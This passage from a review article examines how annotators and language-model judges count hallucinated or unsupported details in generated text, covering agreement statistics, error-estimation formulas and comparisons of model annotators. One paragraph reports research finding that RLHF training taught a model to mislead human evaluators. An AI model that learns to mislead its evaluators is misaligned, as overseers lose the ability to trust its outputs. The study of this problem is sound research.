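| Existing generator, full texts | 97.4% | 55.0% | 4.45 |
| Ordinary generator, truncated texts | 93.5% | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Design with separate parts, full texts | 99.6% | 76.6% | 4.46 |

About two thirds of the human texts (68%) diverged from their fact boxes, a higher share than for any generator, but their fluency and coverage were excellent. The existing generator and the new design had almost the same coverage and similar fluency, yet they differed by more than 20 percentage points in how often their texts stayed within the fact box. The fluency and coverage results alone would not have revealed this main difference between them.

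The generator trained on truncated texts produced the fewest unsupported details but scored lowest on fluency and coverage. One fact box describes Wayne R. Dynes as a professor, historian and encyclopedist and gives his date of birth. This generator wrote only that he "is a professor". The existing generator was more informative but gave him a post at the University of Texas at Austin, which the box does not mention.

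Rebuffel and colleagues had no human ratings of the ordinary generator trained on full WikiBio texts, so these results don't isolate the effect of truncation. They made that comparison on ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables and sentences that is harder to learn from. Truncation raised the share of outputs with no unsupported content from 20.6% to 50.0%, but the share that was at least mostly fluent fell from 55.9% to 29.4%. Coverage fell slightly, from 2.82 table cells to 2.71. All the percentages are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that annotators judged only 34 tables, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

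This probably happened because deleting words turned many training sentences into fragments, which the generator learned to imitate. The trade-off is not inevitable. On the same ToTTo tables, 55.9% of the outputs from the design with separate parts had no unsupported content, and 91.2% were at least mostly fluent.

### Whether confident wording hides errors

Style may also affect the count itself, if annotators trust well-written text and check it less. The best evidence concerns assertive wording rather than fluency. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions from specifications and answer how-to questions. The models wrote with hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive, with hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, and, for comparison, with neither.

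Crowd workers marked whether each output contained various kinds of error. For factual errors, they had to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. They also marked inconsistencies, which Hosking and colleagues define as misrepresenting or changing information from the request. For summaries and product descriptions, the request contains the source, so an inconsistency is roughly a contradicted detail. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of outputs with an error, excluding refusals.

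| Wording | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd reported fewer errors as the wording became more confident, while the researchers found more. For factual errors, the crowd's rate was 57% of the researchers' rate with cautious wording, 21% with no instruction and 9% with assertive wording. For inconsistencies, the figures were 58%, 33% and 13%.

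The researchers' own figures are the weaker part of this evidence. They knew what they were testing and concede that their judgements are not strictly unbiased. The percentages also appear to come from groups of only about 50 to 60 outputs per style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. But the crowd's rate fell by more than two thirds between cautious and assertive wording, which a constant true error rate would not explain.

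The instructions also affected length, with cautious outputs tending to be shorter. Hosking and colleagues suggest that these outputs contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowd workers still reported more errors in them, which makes the result more convincing. More complex language made no significant difference to the number of factual errors the workers reported.

Another experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests how style could have this effect. They showed workers some answers paired with the wrong request. The mismatch does not change whether an answer's statements are true, but workers marked more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of the whole answer influences how they judge each kind of error.

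*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the related finding that evaluators misjudged a model's answers to questions 58.5% of the time after training that rewarded human approval, up from 42.9% before. Neither study measured added details separately, so it's unclear whether a confident tone would also make annotators more likely to miss an unsupported detail such as a sold-out crowd. Splitting a text into atomic facts might weaken the effect, since a list of short statements loses most of the original tone.

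### When nearly every text is fluent

Fluency ratings have become less useful as models have improved. Hosking and colleagues found fluency errors in only about 1% of outputs and left them out of their experiment on wording. They also used error types to predict the overall quality scores given by a separate group of workers. Fluency errors were too rare to contribute to the prediction. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the scores, but far less than refusals to answer.

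If almost every text gets a high fluency rating, the correlation between fluency and any other quality tends to fall, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Let r be the correlation among texts of widely varying fluency, and let u be the standard deviation of fluency in a new set of texts divided by its standard deviation in the old set. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the new correlation is

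r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

If fluency now varies only a quarter as much as it did in the AMR survey, where r = 0.58, then r′ is 0.145 / √(0.664 + 0.021), or about 0.18. A low correlation among current models may therefore only mean that their fluency hardly varies.

In the English results of Markle and colleagues, the strong positive correlation between average fluency and average adequacy depended on the two least fluent systems. Across all five systems, whose fluency averages ranged from 1.44 to 3.59 out of 4, the correlation is 0.93. Among the three most fluent, whose fluency averages lie within 0.22 of each other, it is −0.89, though three systems are too few to establish a negative relationship. The most fluent system scored higher on fluency than the human reference texts, which averaged 3.35, but its adequacy was only 2.71.

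Checking directly for hallucinations can distinguish systems that have similar fluency ratings. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, compared three ways of turning short lists of facts into text: BART, an older neural network they trained on examples of the task; the language model Llama 3.3 70B; and a rule-based program written by a team of language-model agents. Six experts answered yes-or-no questions about each system's output for 100 inputs. They counted slips such as a misspelt name as minor hallucinations and unsupported facts as major ones.

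| System | Disfluent | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 20% | 22% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Rule-based program | 19% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The systems were almost equally fluent, but their rates of major hallucination ranged from 0 to 40%. A system with no major hallucinations in 100 texts could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, so the gap between the program and Llama is less certain than that between either of them and BART. Agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.83 across all questions.

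Additions don't always differ significantly between systems, though. *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages with Out-of-the-box Large Language Models* (2024) had people judge fluency, additions and omissions separately in English texts, including some by GPT-3.5. Only omissions differed significantly between systems.

Newer models still add unsupported claims to fluent text. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise clinical trials and told them to use only the trial record. One annotator scored 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). Unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, followed by the accuracy of numerical results at 2.29. The annotator scored outcome coverage separately, so omissions were not mixed with unsupported claims as they would be in a single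 adequacy rating.

Even this separate score is less informative than a count. An average of 1.55 could mean that 45% of the summaries got the lowest score and the rest a 2, or that 73% got the lowest score and the rest a 3.

*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) reports a partial correlation of −0.08 between fluency and faithfulness, controlling for paragraph length. The relationship was consistently negative for human translations but weaker, and sometimes positive, for machine translations. Faithfulness was scored automatically, so the result has limited bearing on human judgements.

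### Keeping the judgements apart

Fluency and adequacy can also appear more closely related than they are when the same person rates both at once. Novikova and colleagues tested this with 100 outputs from each of three systems. In one version, crowd workers saw the source and rated naturalness (their term for fluency), informativeness and overall quality together. In the other, they rated each quality in a separate task and did not see the source when rating naturalness. On a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and overall quality was 0.54 in the combined task and −0.01 in the separate ones.

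Little of the 0.54 correlation can have come from the texts, because different workers hardly agreed on either rating in the combined task. Agreement was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for overall quality, on a measure where 1 is perfect. More likely, each worker formed one impression of a text and gave it similar marks for both. Noise alone doesn't explain the near-zero correlation in the separate tasks. With the most reliable of the three rating methods, agreement rose to 0.42 for naturalness and 0.68 for overall quality, and the correlation was still only −0.04. But the separate tasks also hid the source for naturalness, so the experiment doesn't show whether separating the ratings or hiding the source mattered more.

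*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used the same precautions to compare 21 systems. Annotators judged naturalness and quality in separate tasks, and they did not see the source when judging naturalness. The paper had no informativeness rating because the human texts in the training data often left out part of the source.

Markle and colleagues had raters judge fluency first, without the reference text. In a separate survey, the same raters then compared the same outputs with the reference to judge adequacy. This order prevents knowledge of the intended meaning from influencing the fluency rating, but raters' opinions of how well each sentence reads can still influence the adequacy rating. Having different people judge adequacy would remove that influence but require more raters.

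Checking an output for errors also affects the overall rating a person then gives it. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from workers who had just checked each output for errors and from others who had not. For almost every kind of error, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors. Researchers who want to know how much ordinary readers mind unsupported details should therefore get overall ratings from people who have not been looking for them.

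Adding fluency and adequacy ratings together loses much of the information gained by rating them separately. Markle and colleagues report the sum of the two ratings for each system. In Chinese, two systems have almost the same sum, 4.57 and 4.55, but the first scored 2.28 for fluency and 2.29 for adequacy, while the second scored 1.76 and 2.79.

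## What annotators miss and where they disagree

A count of unsupported details can be too low because annotators overlook errors, or too high because they mark text that the source supports. In a report on the Rivers' game, one annotator may miss the unsupported "injury-hit", and another may mark Adams's 5 rebounds as wrong after looking at the wrong row of the table. Annotators can also disagree without either making a mistake, because the wording or the rules allow two answers. For example, two careful annotators may disagree about whether 98–91 was a "close" game.

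A researcher can often tell these problems apart by showing annotators each other's marks and the evidence. Someone who overlooked the injuries will usually accept the error once a colleague points it out, and someone who misread the table will withdraw the mark, but annotators who disagree about "close" will continue to disagree. A single agreement figure combines all three problems.

### Errors that annotators overlook

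*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compares how many errors different procedures find in the same texts. The texts are 96 one-paragraph summaries that language models wrote of 32 short stories from Reddit. Fiction is a hard test because it leaves much unstated, so a wrong summary can seem right until someone points out the problem.

Subbiah and colleagues first compared groups of annotators. Four workers from each of two platforms judged every summary, and a summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. Workers on Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, while those on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, passed 64%. The researchers say they passed 45% themselves, but their detailed results show that they passed 55% and rejected 45%, so they may have swapped the two figures. Either way, a developer who hired only Mechanical Turk workers would have concluded that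 nearly all the summaries were acceptable.

The researchers then dropped Mechanical Turk and compared three procedures. In the first, three Upwork annotators judged each sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. In the third, three new Upwork workers judged whole summaries after reading a list of possible errors drafted by GPT-4. The researchers removed false alarms from the third procedure's results and merged them with the results of the other two, which gave 60 unfaithful summaries.

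| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found | Share of the 60 | Found by this procedure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 58% | 2 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 72% | 4 |
| With a list of possible errors | 50 | 83% | 6 |

Only 20 of the 60 failed under all three procedures. Errors that everyone caught tended to concern the main events, while the others often involved small details or distorted meanings. In one story, a dog wrongly concludes that its name is Tomorrow because a girl says "I'll see you tomorrow" so warmly. The summary calls the dog Tomorrow, and only the researchers objected. In another story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her. In the summary, the same man does both, and only the workers with the list noticed.

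The sentence-by-sentence annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, usually considered excellent, but they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The researchers found more unfaithful summaries, although their kappa was only 0.27 and all three gave the same verdict on 46% of the summaries before discussion. The two kappas aren't directly comparable because one covers sentences and the other whole summaries. Still, annotators can agree closely while overlooking the same errors. Requiring two votes also contributed to the misses, since it discards an error that only one annotator notices.

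StorySumm can't show how often the first two procedures rejected good summaries, because Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error that either one reported. The procedure with the list rejected 65 summaries, 15 of them false alarms. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character the victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The workers accepted this as an error, although she suffers under the curse too.

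### Estimating the errors nobody marked

Suppose two annotators check the same 100 sentences. Each flags four, and two of the sentences they flag are the same. They agree on those two and on the 94 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 96%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9232, and kappa is

κ = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) ≈ 0.48

Neither figure gives the number of errors in the text. The overlap can provide an estimate if every flagged sentence really is wrong and the annotators find errors independently. The second annotator found two of the four errors that the first found, so she seems to find about half of all errors. She found four altogether, which suggests that there are about eight. In general, if the annotators find n₁ and n₂ errors and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

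N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Ecologists use this calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Here it gives 4 × 4 / 2 = 8 errors in total. The annotators found six different errors between them, so they probably missed two.

The StorySumm results allow a rough check of the method. The sentence-by-sentence annotators found 35 unfaithful summaries and the researchers found 43, with 24 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. Together they found 54, and the procedure with the list raised the total to 60. That is close to the estimate, though all three procedures may have missed others.

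Annotators probably don't find errors independently, because some errors are easier for everyone to see. Suppose a text has two obvious errors that both annotators catch and 20 subtle ones that each annotator has a 10% chance of noticing. On average, each annotator flags four errors, and 2.2 of these are flagged by both. The formula then gives about seven errors, although there are 22. Shared training can have the same effect, since both annotators may ignore unsupported claims about injuries if the guidelines never mention them.

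False marks shift the estimate the other way. If the four sentences that only one annotator flagged are all correct, the text contains two errors and both annotators found them. The same marks, with a kappa of 0.48, could therefore come from a text with two errors or one with more than 20. A third person can settle the four disputed sentences, but someone also has to check the 94 sentences that neither annotator flagged to find errors they both missed.

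### Correct text marked as wrong

False marks were the main problem in a study of short hotel advertisements. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write "highlights", usually a single sentence, from hotel descriptions. They hired 124 crowd workers to mark errors in 496 highlights, with two workers on each. The workers were native English speakers with approval rates above 90%. The researchers ran three pilot studies, offered a bonus for careful work, and spent almost £800 in total.

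Each worker judged ten highlights, two of which were attention checks. One check described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. About 76% of the workers marked an error in it, but only 39% chose the right error type. The other check was a highlight that the researchers had carefully checked and found correct, and only 51% of the workers left it unmarked. The published version reports that 33% passed both checks, while an earlier preprint by Schmidtová and colleagues reported 24%.

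Experts from trivago, the travel company where the study took place, then checked 60 of the workers' marks, 20 for each of three types of error, and found no error in 32. The workers had flagged 42% of the highlights, so if these 60 marks were typical, the true share with an error would be closer to 20%, plus any the workers missed. The experts checked only marked text, so the study doesn't measure how many ordinary errors the workers missed.

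Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers could not quickly find a fact in a long description, they marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. Added details are especially prone to this mistake because an annotator can confirm a supported detail by finding it once, but has to check the whole source to be sure that a detail is missing. Hurried searching may also have contributed to the inflated counts in the basketball repetition by González-Corbelle and colleagues.

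As with the basketball summaries of Sundararajan and colleagues, the annotators of the hotel highlights produced similar totals but often disagreed about individual marks. They worked in two groups with slightly different instructions, and one worker from each group annotated each highlight. One group made 320 marks and the other 315, and each flagged 42% of the highlights. On a scale where 1 means that every mark in one group overlapped a mark in the other, the groups scored about 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones. When the type of error also had to match, the scores fell to about 0.20 and 0.11.

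The preprint concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgement may be subjective. The published version is less categorical and suggests having more people judge fewer texts, or using only annotators who have passed several qualification tests. Thomson and Reiter took the second approach for basketball stories, at a much higher cost per text.

### Students and specialists

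There is some evidence that hiring specialists helps. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2022 evaluation of machine-written definitions of scientific terms. Raters decided whether each definition contained a factual error and, if so, scored its severity from 1 to 4. They had no source document and searched the web when unsure, so they judged factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source.

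Two doctoral students in psychology judged all 300 definitions. Two medical students also judged the 174 medical ones, and a physics student and a physicist with a doctorate-level background judged the 42 from physics. The table shows how often each pair agreed on whether there was an error, and Krippendorff's alpha for that judgment and for severity.

| Raters | Same verdict | Alpha, error or not | Alpha, severity | Definitions both called wrong |
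|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 80% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 40% |
| Psychology | 76% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Medicine | 86% | 0.68 | 0.51 | 59% |
| Physics | 98% | 0.79 | 0.37 | 93% |

Florescu and colleagues conclude that only experts in the field should judge such definitions. Their results suggest this but don't establish it, because the specialists judged different sets of definitions from the psychologists, and the medical and physics definitions may have been easier to agree on. The physics figure is also sensitive to a single rating. The two raters disagreed about only one of the 42 definitions and jointly accepted only two. If one rater had rejected one of those two, alpha would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.48.

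Time may have mattered as well as knowledge. The psychology students reported spending about three hours on the 300 definitions, or about 36 seconds each, including any web searches. The researchers had allowed twice as long.

Specialists may also be stricter. One rater who was studying medicine explained that medical information should be complete and very precise. All the raters had difficulty with incomplete or slightly inaccurate definitions, partly because nobody had told them whether leaving something out made a definition wrong. Specialist knowledge did even less to settle how serious an error was, so counts weighted by severity may be less reliable than plain counts.

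The choice of raters also changed which system looked best. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of the third's. The psychology students' figures for the same systems were 57%, 51% and 54%. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, compared the two studies and found that only one of the three pairwise rankings had held. None held when one rater's objection was enough to count as an error, because all three systems then had an error rate of 78%. The coefficient of variation averaged 59 across the three systems when both raters had to object and 39 when one was enough. Belz and colleagues consider anything above about 30 poor.

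Several procedures are needed even when the annotators are experts. In StorySumm, researchers experienced in judging faithfulness discussed every disagreement and spent about ten hours on the task, but they still missed 17 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

### How the task and the texts affect agreement

Agreement can be very high when annotators have less to find and decide. In *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged answers by 17 language models to 827 questions in Arabic. Cohen's kappa for each model ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question and gave each response a single label, so they did not have to search a long document or decide where one error ended and another began.

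A verified answer can help annotators notice a false premise in a question. A model was asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and answered "In the year 1945". He did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus, and the dataset labels the answer as a hallucination. An annotator with only the question and a biography might have found the date and accepted the answer.

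Even with verified answers, annotators agree less as the distinctions become finer. In a second collection used by Alansari and colleagues, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 for its narrower type.

Agreement also depends on the choice of texts. In their study of image descriptions and answers to questions about images, Mickus and colleagues had the same annotators judge three kinds of text: random model outputs, outputs selected with another model's help to include more hallucinations, and texts that people had written to contain an error. The annotators checked each text against an image rather than a source document. Agreement on whether a text contained a hallucination was 0.41 for the random outputs, 0.46 for the selected ones and 0.57 for the human-written ones. On the measure they used, this means that pairs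 of annotators gave the same verdict on about 71%, 73% and 79% of the texts.

Since the annotators were the same, the difference must come from the texts. The likely reason is that the writers were told to make their mistakes discoverable from the image, while a model's mistakes can be much harder to identify. Agreement also ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 across the models that generated the texts, and from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, though each language had its own annotators. The exact figures for images may not hold for tables or documents.

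### Disagreement that more care would not remove

Even annotators who have shown that they are paying attention disagree about some details. Schmidtová and colleagues also analysed an older set of 120 hotel highlights, each judged by 30 people. They excluded everyone who had missed a very prominent hallucination, which left 19 to 22 judgements per highlight. The remaining annotators mostly agreed about blatant errors but often disagreed about subtle ones. For example, a "pool" may be for swimming or billiards. Rereading the description also cannot settle whether a hotel 10 km from an attraction is close, because that may depend on whether the guest has a car or is on foot.

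The researchers kept the percentage of annotators who objected to each detail instead of reducing it to a majority verdict, which would treat a detail that 11 of 20 people reject the same as one that all 20 reject. The percentage doesn't show why annotators disagree, however. A detail that a quarter of them reject may be open to interpretation, or it may be a definite error that most of them overlooked.

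Written reasons can help separate these cases. In StorySumm, annotators who judged single sentences had to briefly explain each rejection, so another person could check the objection against the story. Discussion can help too, but it can also hide real disagreement. The StorySumm researchers discussed every disputed summary until they agreed, and removed stories that were too ambiguous to agree on. The final labels therefore leave out some of the disagreement that the original stories would have caused.

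Labels for doubtful cases, such as those of Bao and colleagues, keep such disagreement visible, but later researchers may drop them. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which combines six collections of marked text, converts these labels to either hallucinated or not hallucinated. A program tested on the benchmark then gets no credit for recognising that a case is doubtful.

### What studies report about their annotators

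Readers can't judge whether any of these problems affected a count unless the researchers describe how they obtained it, and many don't. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. About half concerned summarisation. Most compared the text with its source, seven used outside knowledge as the standard, and in 11 papers the standard was unclear. The definitions often didn't make clear whether a detail had to contradict the standard or merely lack support.

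Five of the evaluations did not define hallucination. One that did define it told annotators to assign a 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct, gibberish also gets this". This rule puts a single wrong detail and complete nonsense in the same category, so nobody could count the errors from the results.

Of the 64 evaluations, 27 gave no figure for agreement. The reviewers classified agreement in the other 37 as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. They suspect that researchers with poor agreement often leave the figure out, partly because they fear that reporting it will lead to rejection. The reviewers can't test this directly, but two low results out of 37 is surprisingly few for a task on which annotators so often disagree.

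*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. It reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts for any quality, not just hallucination. The table compares how often the two reviews found key information.

| Information in the paper | 64 evaluations of hallucination | 284 papers on longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 83% | 77% |
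| Guidelines for annotators | 72% | About 50% |
| A figure for agreement | 58% | 46% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 34% | 22% |

Both reviews were lenient, since even a vague statement could count. Although 46 of the hallucination evaluations described their guidelines in some form, only six included examples, which matter most in cases such as the missing disease or the green jacket. Only eight of the 64 supplied all ten kinds of information that the reviewers looked for. Mei and colleagues checked for 20 items and found that studies reported a median of seven, although they would expect most studies to report about 15 or 16. Their own coding also involved disagreement, with a kappa of 0.51 in a test on five papers for yes-or-no questions, many of them about whether a paper reported a particular item.

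None of the 284 papers calculated in advance how many texts it needed to detect a difference between systems. The median sample was 170 texts. Suppose researchers judge 170 texts from each of two systems and find an unsupported detail in 10% of one system's texts and 15% of the other's. That difference could easily be due to chance, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

The hallucination reviewers recommend that researchers use an existing definition where possible, give concrete examples, and state what annotators should compare the text with and whether unverifiable details count. Researchers who need a new definition should test it on annotators first. Both the hallucination reviewers and Mei and colleagues want researchers to report agreement along with the steps they took to ensure quality. The hallucination reviewers also ask conference referees not to reject a paper for low agreement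 if the researchers took proper care, because some tasks are inherently subjective. Mei and colleagues add that agreement alone does not show that an evaluation is good.

For counts of unsupported details, two further figures would help. Researchers can plant known errors to estimate the share that annotators find, and have an expert check a sample of marks to estimate the share that are real. A corrected count is then

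number of marks × share of marks that are real / share of errors found

If annotators make 200 marks, 70% of the checked marks are real errors, and they find 80% of the planted errors, the estimate is 200 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 175 errors. This will still be too low if the planted errors are easier to notice than the generator's own.

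## Using language models to assist or replace annotators

Annotators are slow, miss errors and sometimes mark correct text as wrong, so researchers increasingly use language models to assist or replace them. Some models only find the passage an annotator needs, some suggest errors or flag doubtful labels for a person to review, and others annotate alone.

### Finding the relevant passage

A highlighting program takes the source and one generated sentence, and returns the source passages most likely to support or contradict that sentence. The annotator still judges whether the source supports the sentence. Ding and colleagues built such a program into their annotation tool because finding the evidence took their annotators longer than anything else.

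Highlighting relevant source passages helps least with added details, because the source has no passage that supports them. Nearly all of Krishna and colleagues' annotators also searched the source for keywords, especially before rejecting a unit. In a small test, the most accurate highlighting program put only 61% of the relevant passages among its first three suggestions, so an annotator who relied on it would mark some supported details as added. Krishna and colleagues recommend highlights only for summaries that are mostly correct or copied almost word for word, and they advise annotators to read the whole source first.

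### Proposing errors and questioning labels

A model can also list possible errors for people to accept or reject. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used 1,650 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled, with an explanation of what was wrong in each unfaithful one. They had a model list every error it could find, even doubtful ones, and judged the suggestions themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had accepted, 128 contained errors.

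The method fails when the reviewer accepts a plausible false suggestion, as some StorySumm workers did with GPT-4's list. It also misses any error that neither the model nor the earlier annotators noticed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped another 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right, so their collection has fewer ambiguous cases than ordinary text.

Other researchers use models to find doubtful labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models judge 640 texts from four datasets. They gave each model four versions of the instructions and averaged all the results for a text into one verdict. When this verdict differed from the human label, two of the researchers judged the text again without seeing the label or the verdict.

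| Collection (160 texts each) | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries from Maynez and colleagues | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the models in about 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. A high-confidence disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a label, but adopting the models' answer in every disagreement would have replaced more correct labels than wrong ones.

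### Annotating alone

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models do all of the annotation. Each model received a text, the guidelines, a list of error types and, where there was one, the source. It returned a list of spans, each with a type and a reason. The three tasks were to find errors in texts generated from data on weather, phones and football matches, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles.

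For the texts generated from data, Kasner and colleagues hired crowd workers from among the 50 of 230 applicants who passed a test. The table compares the models' marks with the workers' on 1,200 texts. The match score is 1 if all marks coincide and 0 if none overlap. The last column shows how closely a model's count for each text followed the workers'.

| Annotator | Marks per text | Match, same error type | Match, any type | Correlation of counts |
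|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 2.5 | | | |
| o3-mini | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The first three models mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowd workers, which is a low standard. The researchers' match with one another was 0.44 on 12 texts. Propaganda was harder for the models. On a chance-corrected measure for spans, expert annotators scored 0.31 with one another before resolving their disagreements, while the best model scored 0.20 against their final annotations. For translation, the best match with professional translators was 0.26, but Kasner and colleagues had too few texts with two human annotators for a fair comparison.

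With language models too, the total can be accurate even when the individual marks are not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made almost as many marks per text as the workers, but often in different places. o3-mini's marks matched the workers' best, but it made 38% fewer than they did. The total also depends on the instructions. In a preliminary test, Llama 3.3 averaged 2.4 marks per text with the standard guidelines, 3.4 without their detailed advice, and 0.8 when told to reason step by step first.

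Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. A worker took 129 seconds per text, and o3-mini took 22.

Some of the disagreement came from the workers' mistakes. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks by models and 108 by workers on the texts generated from data, and judged 48% and 45% fully correct, respectively. Others were partly correct or identified a real problem but gave it the wrong type, which does not affect a plain count. Including these, 73% of the models' marks and 65% of the workers' were at least partly right. The models' sample contained equal numbers of each error type, so these are not the rates for all marks. The models' mistakes included marking rounded figures as errors and claiming that wind speeds were missing from data that contained them.

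Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on their own list of errors. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of those it reported were real. The ratio of its total to the true total is then

errors reported / true errors = share found / share real = 0.67 / 0.66 ≈ 1.02

The model's count would be almost exactly right, although a third of the errors it reported were false and it missed a third of the real ones. When the instruction did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the same model found 26% of the errors and 78% of its reports were real, so its count would be only a third of the true one.

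All four models most often missed added details that were true, such as the name Ryugu in a summary whose source mentions only an asteroid. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o detected 88% of the replacements. A model told to check a text only against its source may therefore still accept unsupported details that it learned were true in training, which would make its count closer to a count of real-world errors. The models also often reported omissions as errors, although they were instructed to check only what the summary contained.

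Smaller programs trained specifically to detect hallucinations have another bias, because the rates they report partly reflect their training examples. In *SHAM-Bench*, a program trained almost entirely on examples containing hallucinations reported too many in collections where they were rare. Another, whose training examples included many summaries with few or no hallucinations, reported too few in summaries from other collections.

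### The standard a model applies

A model judge also needs a definition of an error, and it may not apply that definition as intended. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models each answer 300 questions, giving 900 question–answer pairs. One annotator labelled all 900, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of those 300, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.808.

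The annotators compared each answer with a short reference answer and could look up any claims they could not check against it. They accepted true details that were missing from the reference, so their labels measure factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to the reference.

Seven model judges labelled the same answers under different instructions. A strict instruction defined a hallucination as any claim the reference answer does not support, while a looser one covered only contradictions and false specific details. The table includes the two strongest judges, a program that tests whether the reference entails the answer, and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Kappa is averaged over the three models that wrote the answers. Human annotators labelled 499 answers correct and 401 wrong.

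| Automatic labels | Kappa with human labels | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, strict instruction | 0.19 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, looser instruction | 0.72 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict instruction | 0.72 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looser instruction | 0.74 | 54 | 58 |
| Entailment program | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |
| Word overlap | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |

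GPT-5.4's 381 rejections are not necessarily mistakes. If the reference answer is "Paris", almost anything an answer adds is unsupported, and the strict instruction was to reject such answers. GPT-5.4 seems to have applied that instruction literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar verdicts under both instructions. Researchers therefore can't assume that a capable model will apply the standard they intend. The results don't show which judge would be better at counting unsupported details, because Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels based on the strict rule.

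With the looser instruction, the best judge came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.74 that falls within the 95% confidence interval for the two annotators (0.73 to 0.88). Newer models have since surpassed both judges, so these scores don't show the best that models can now do.

### Missed errors or wrong labels

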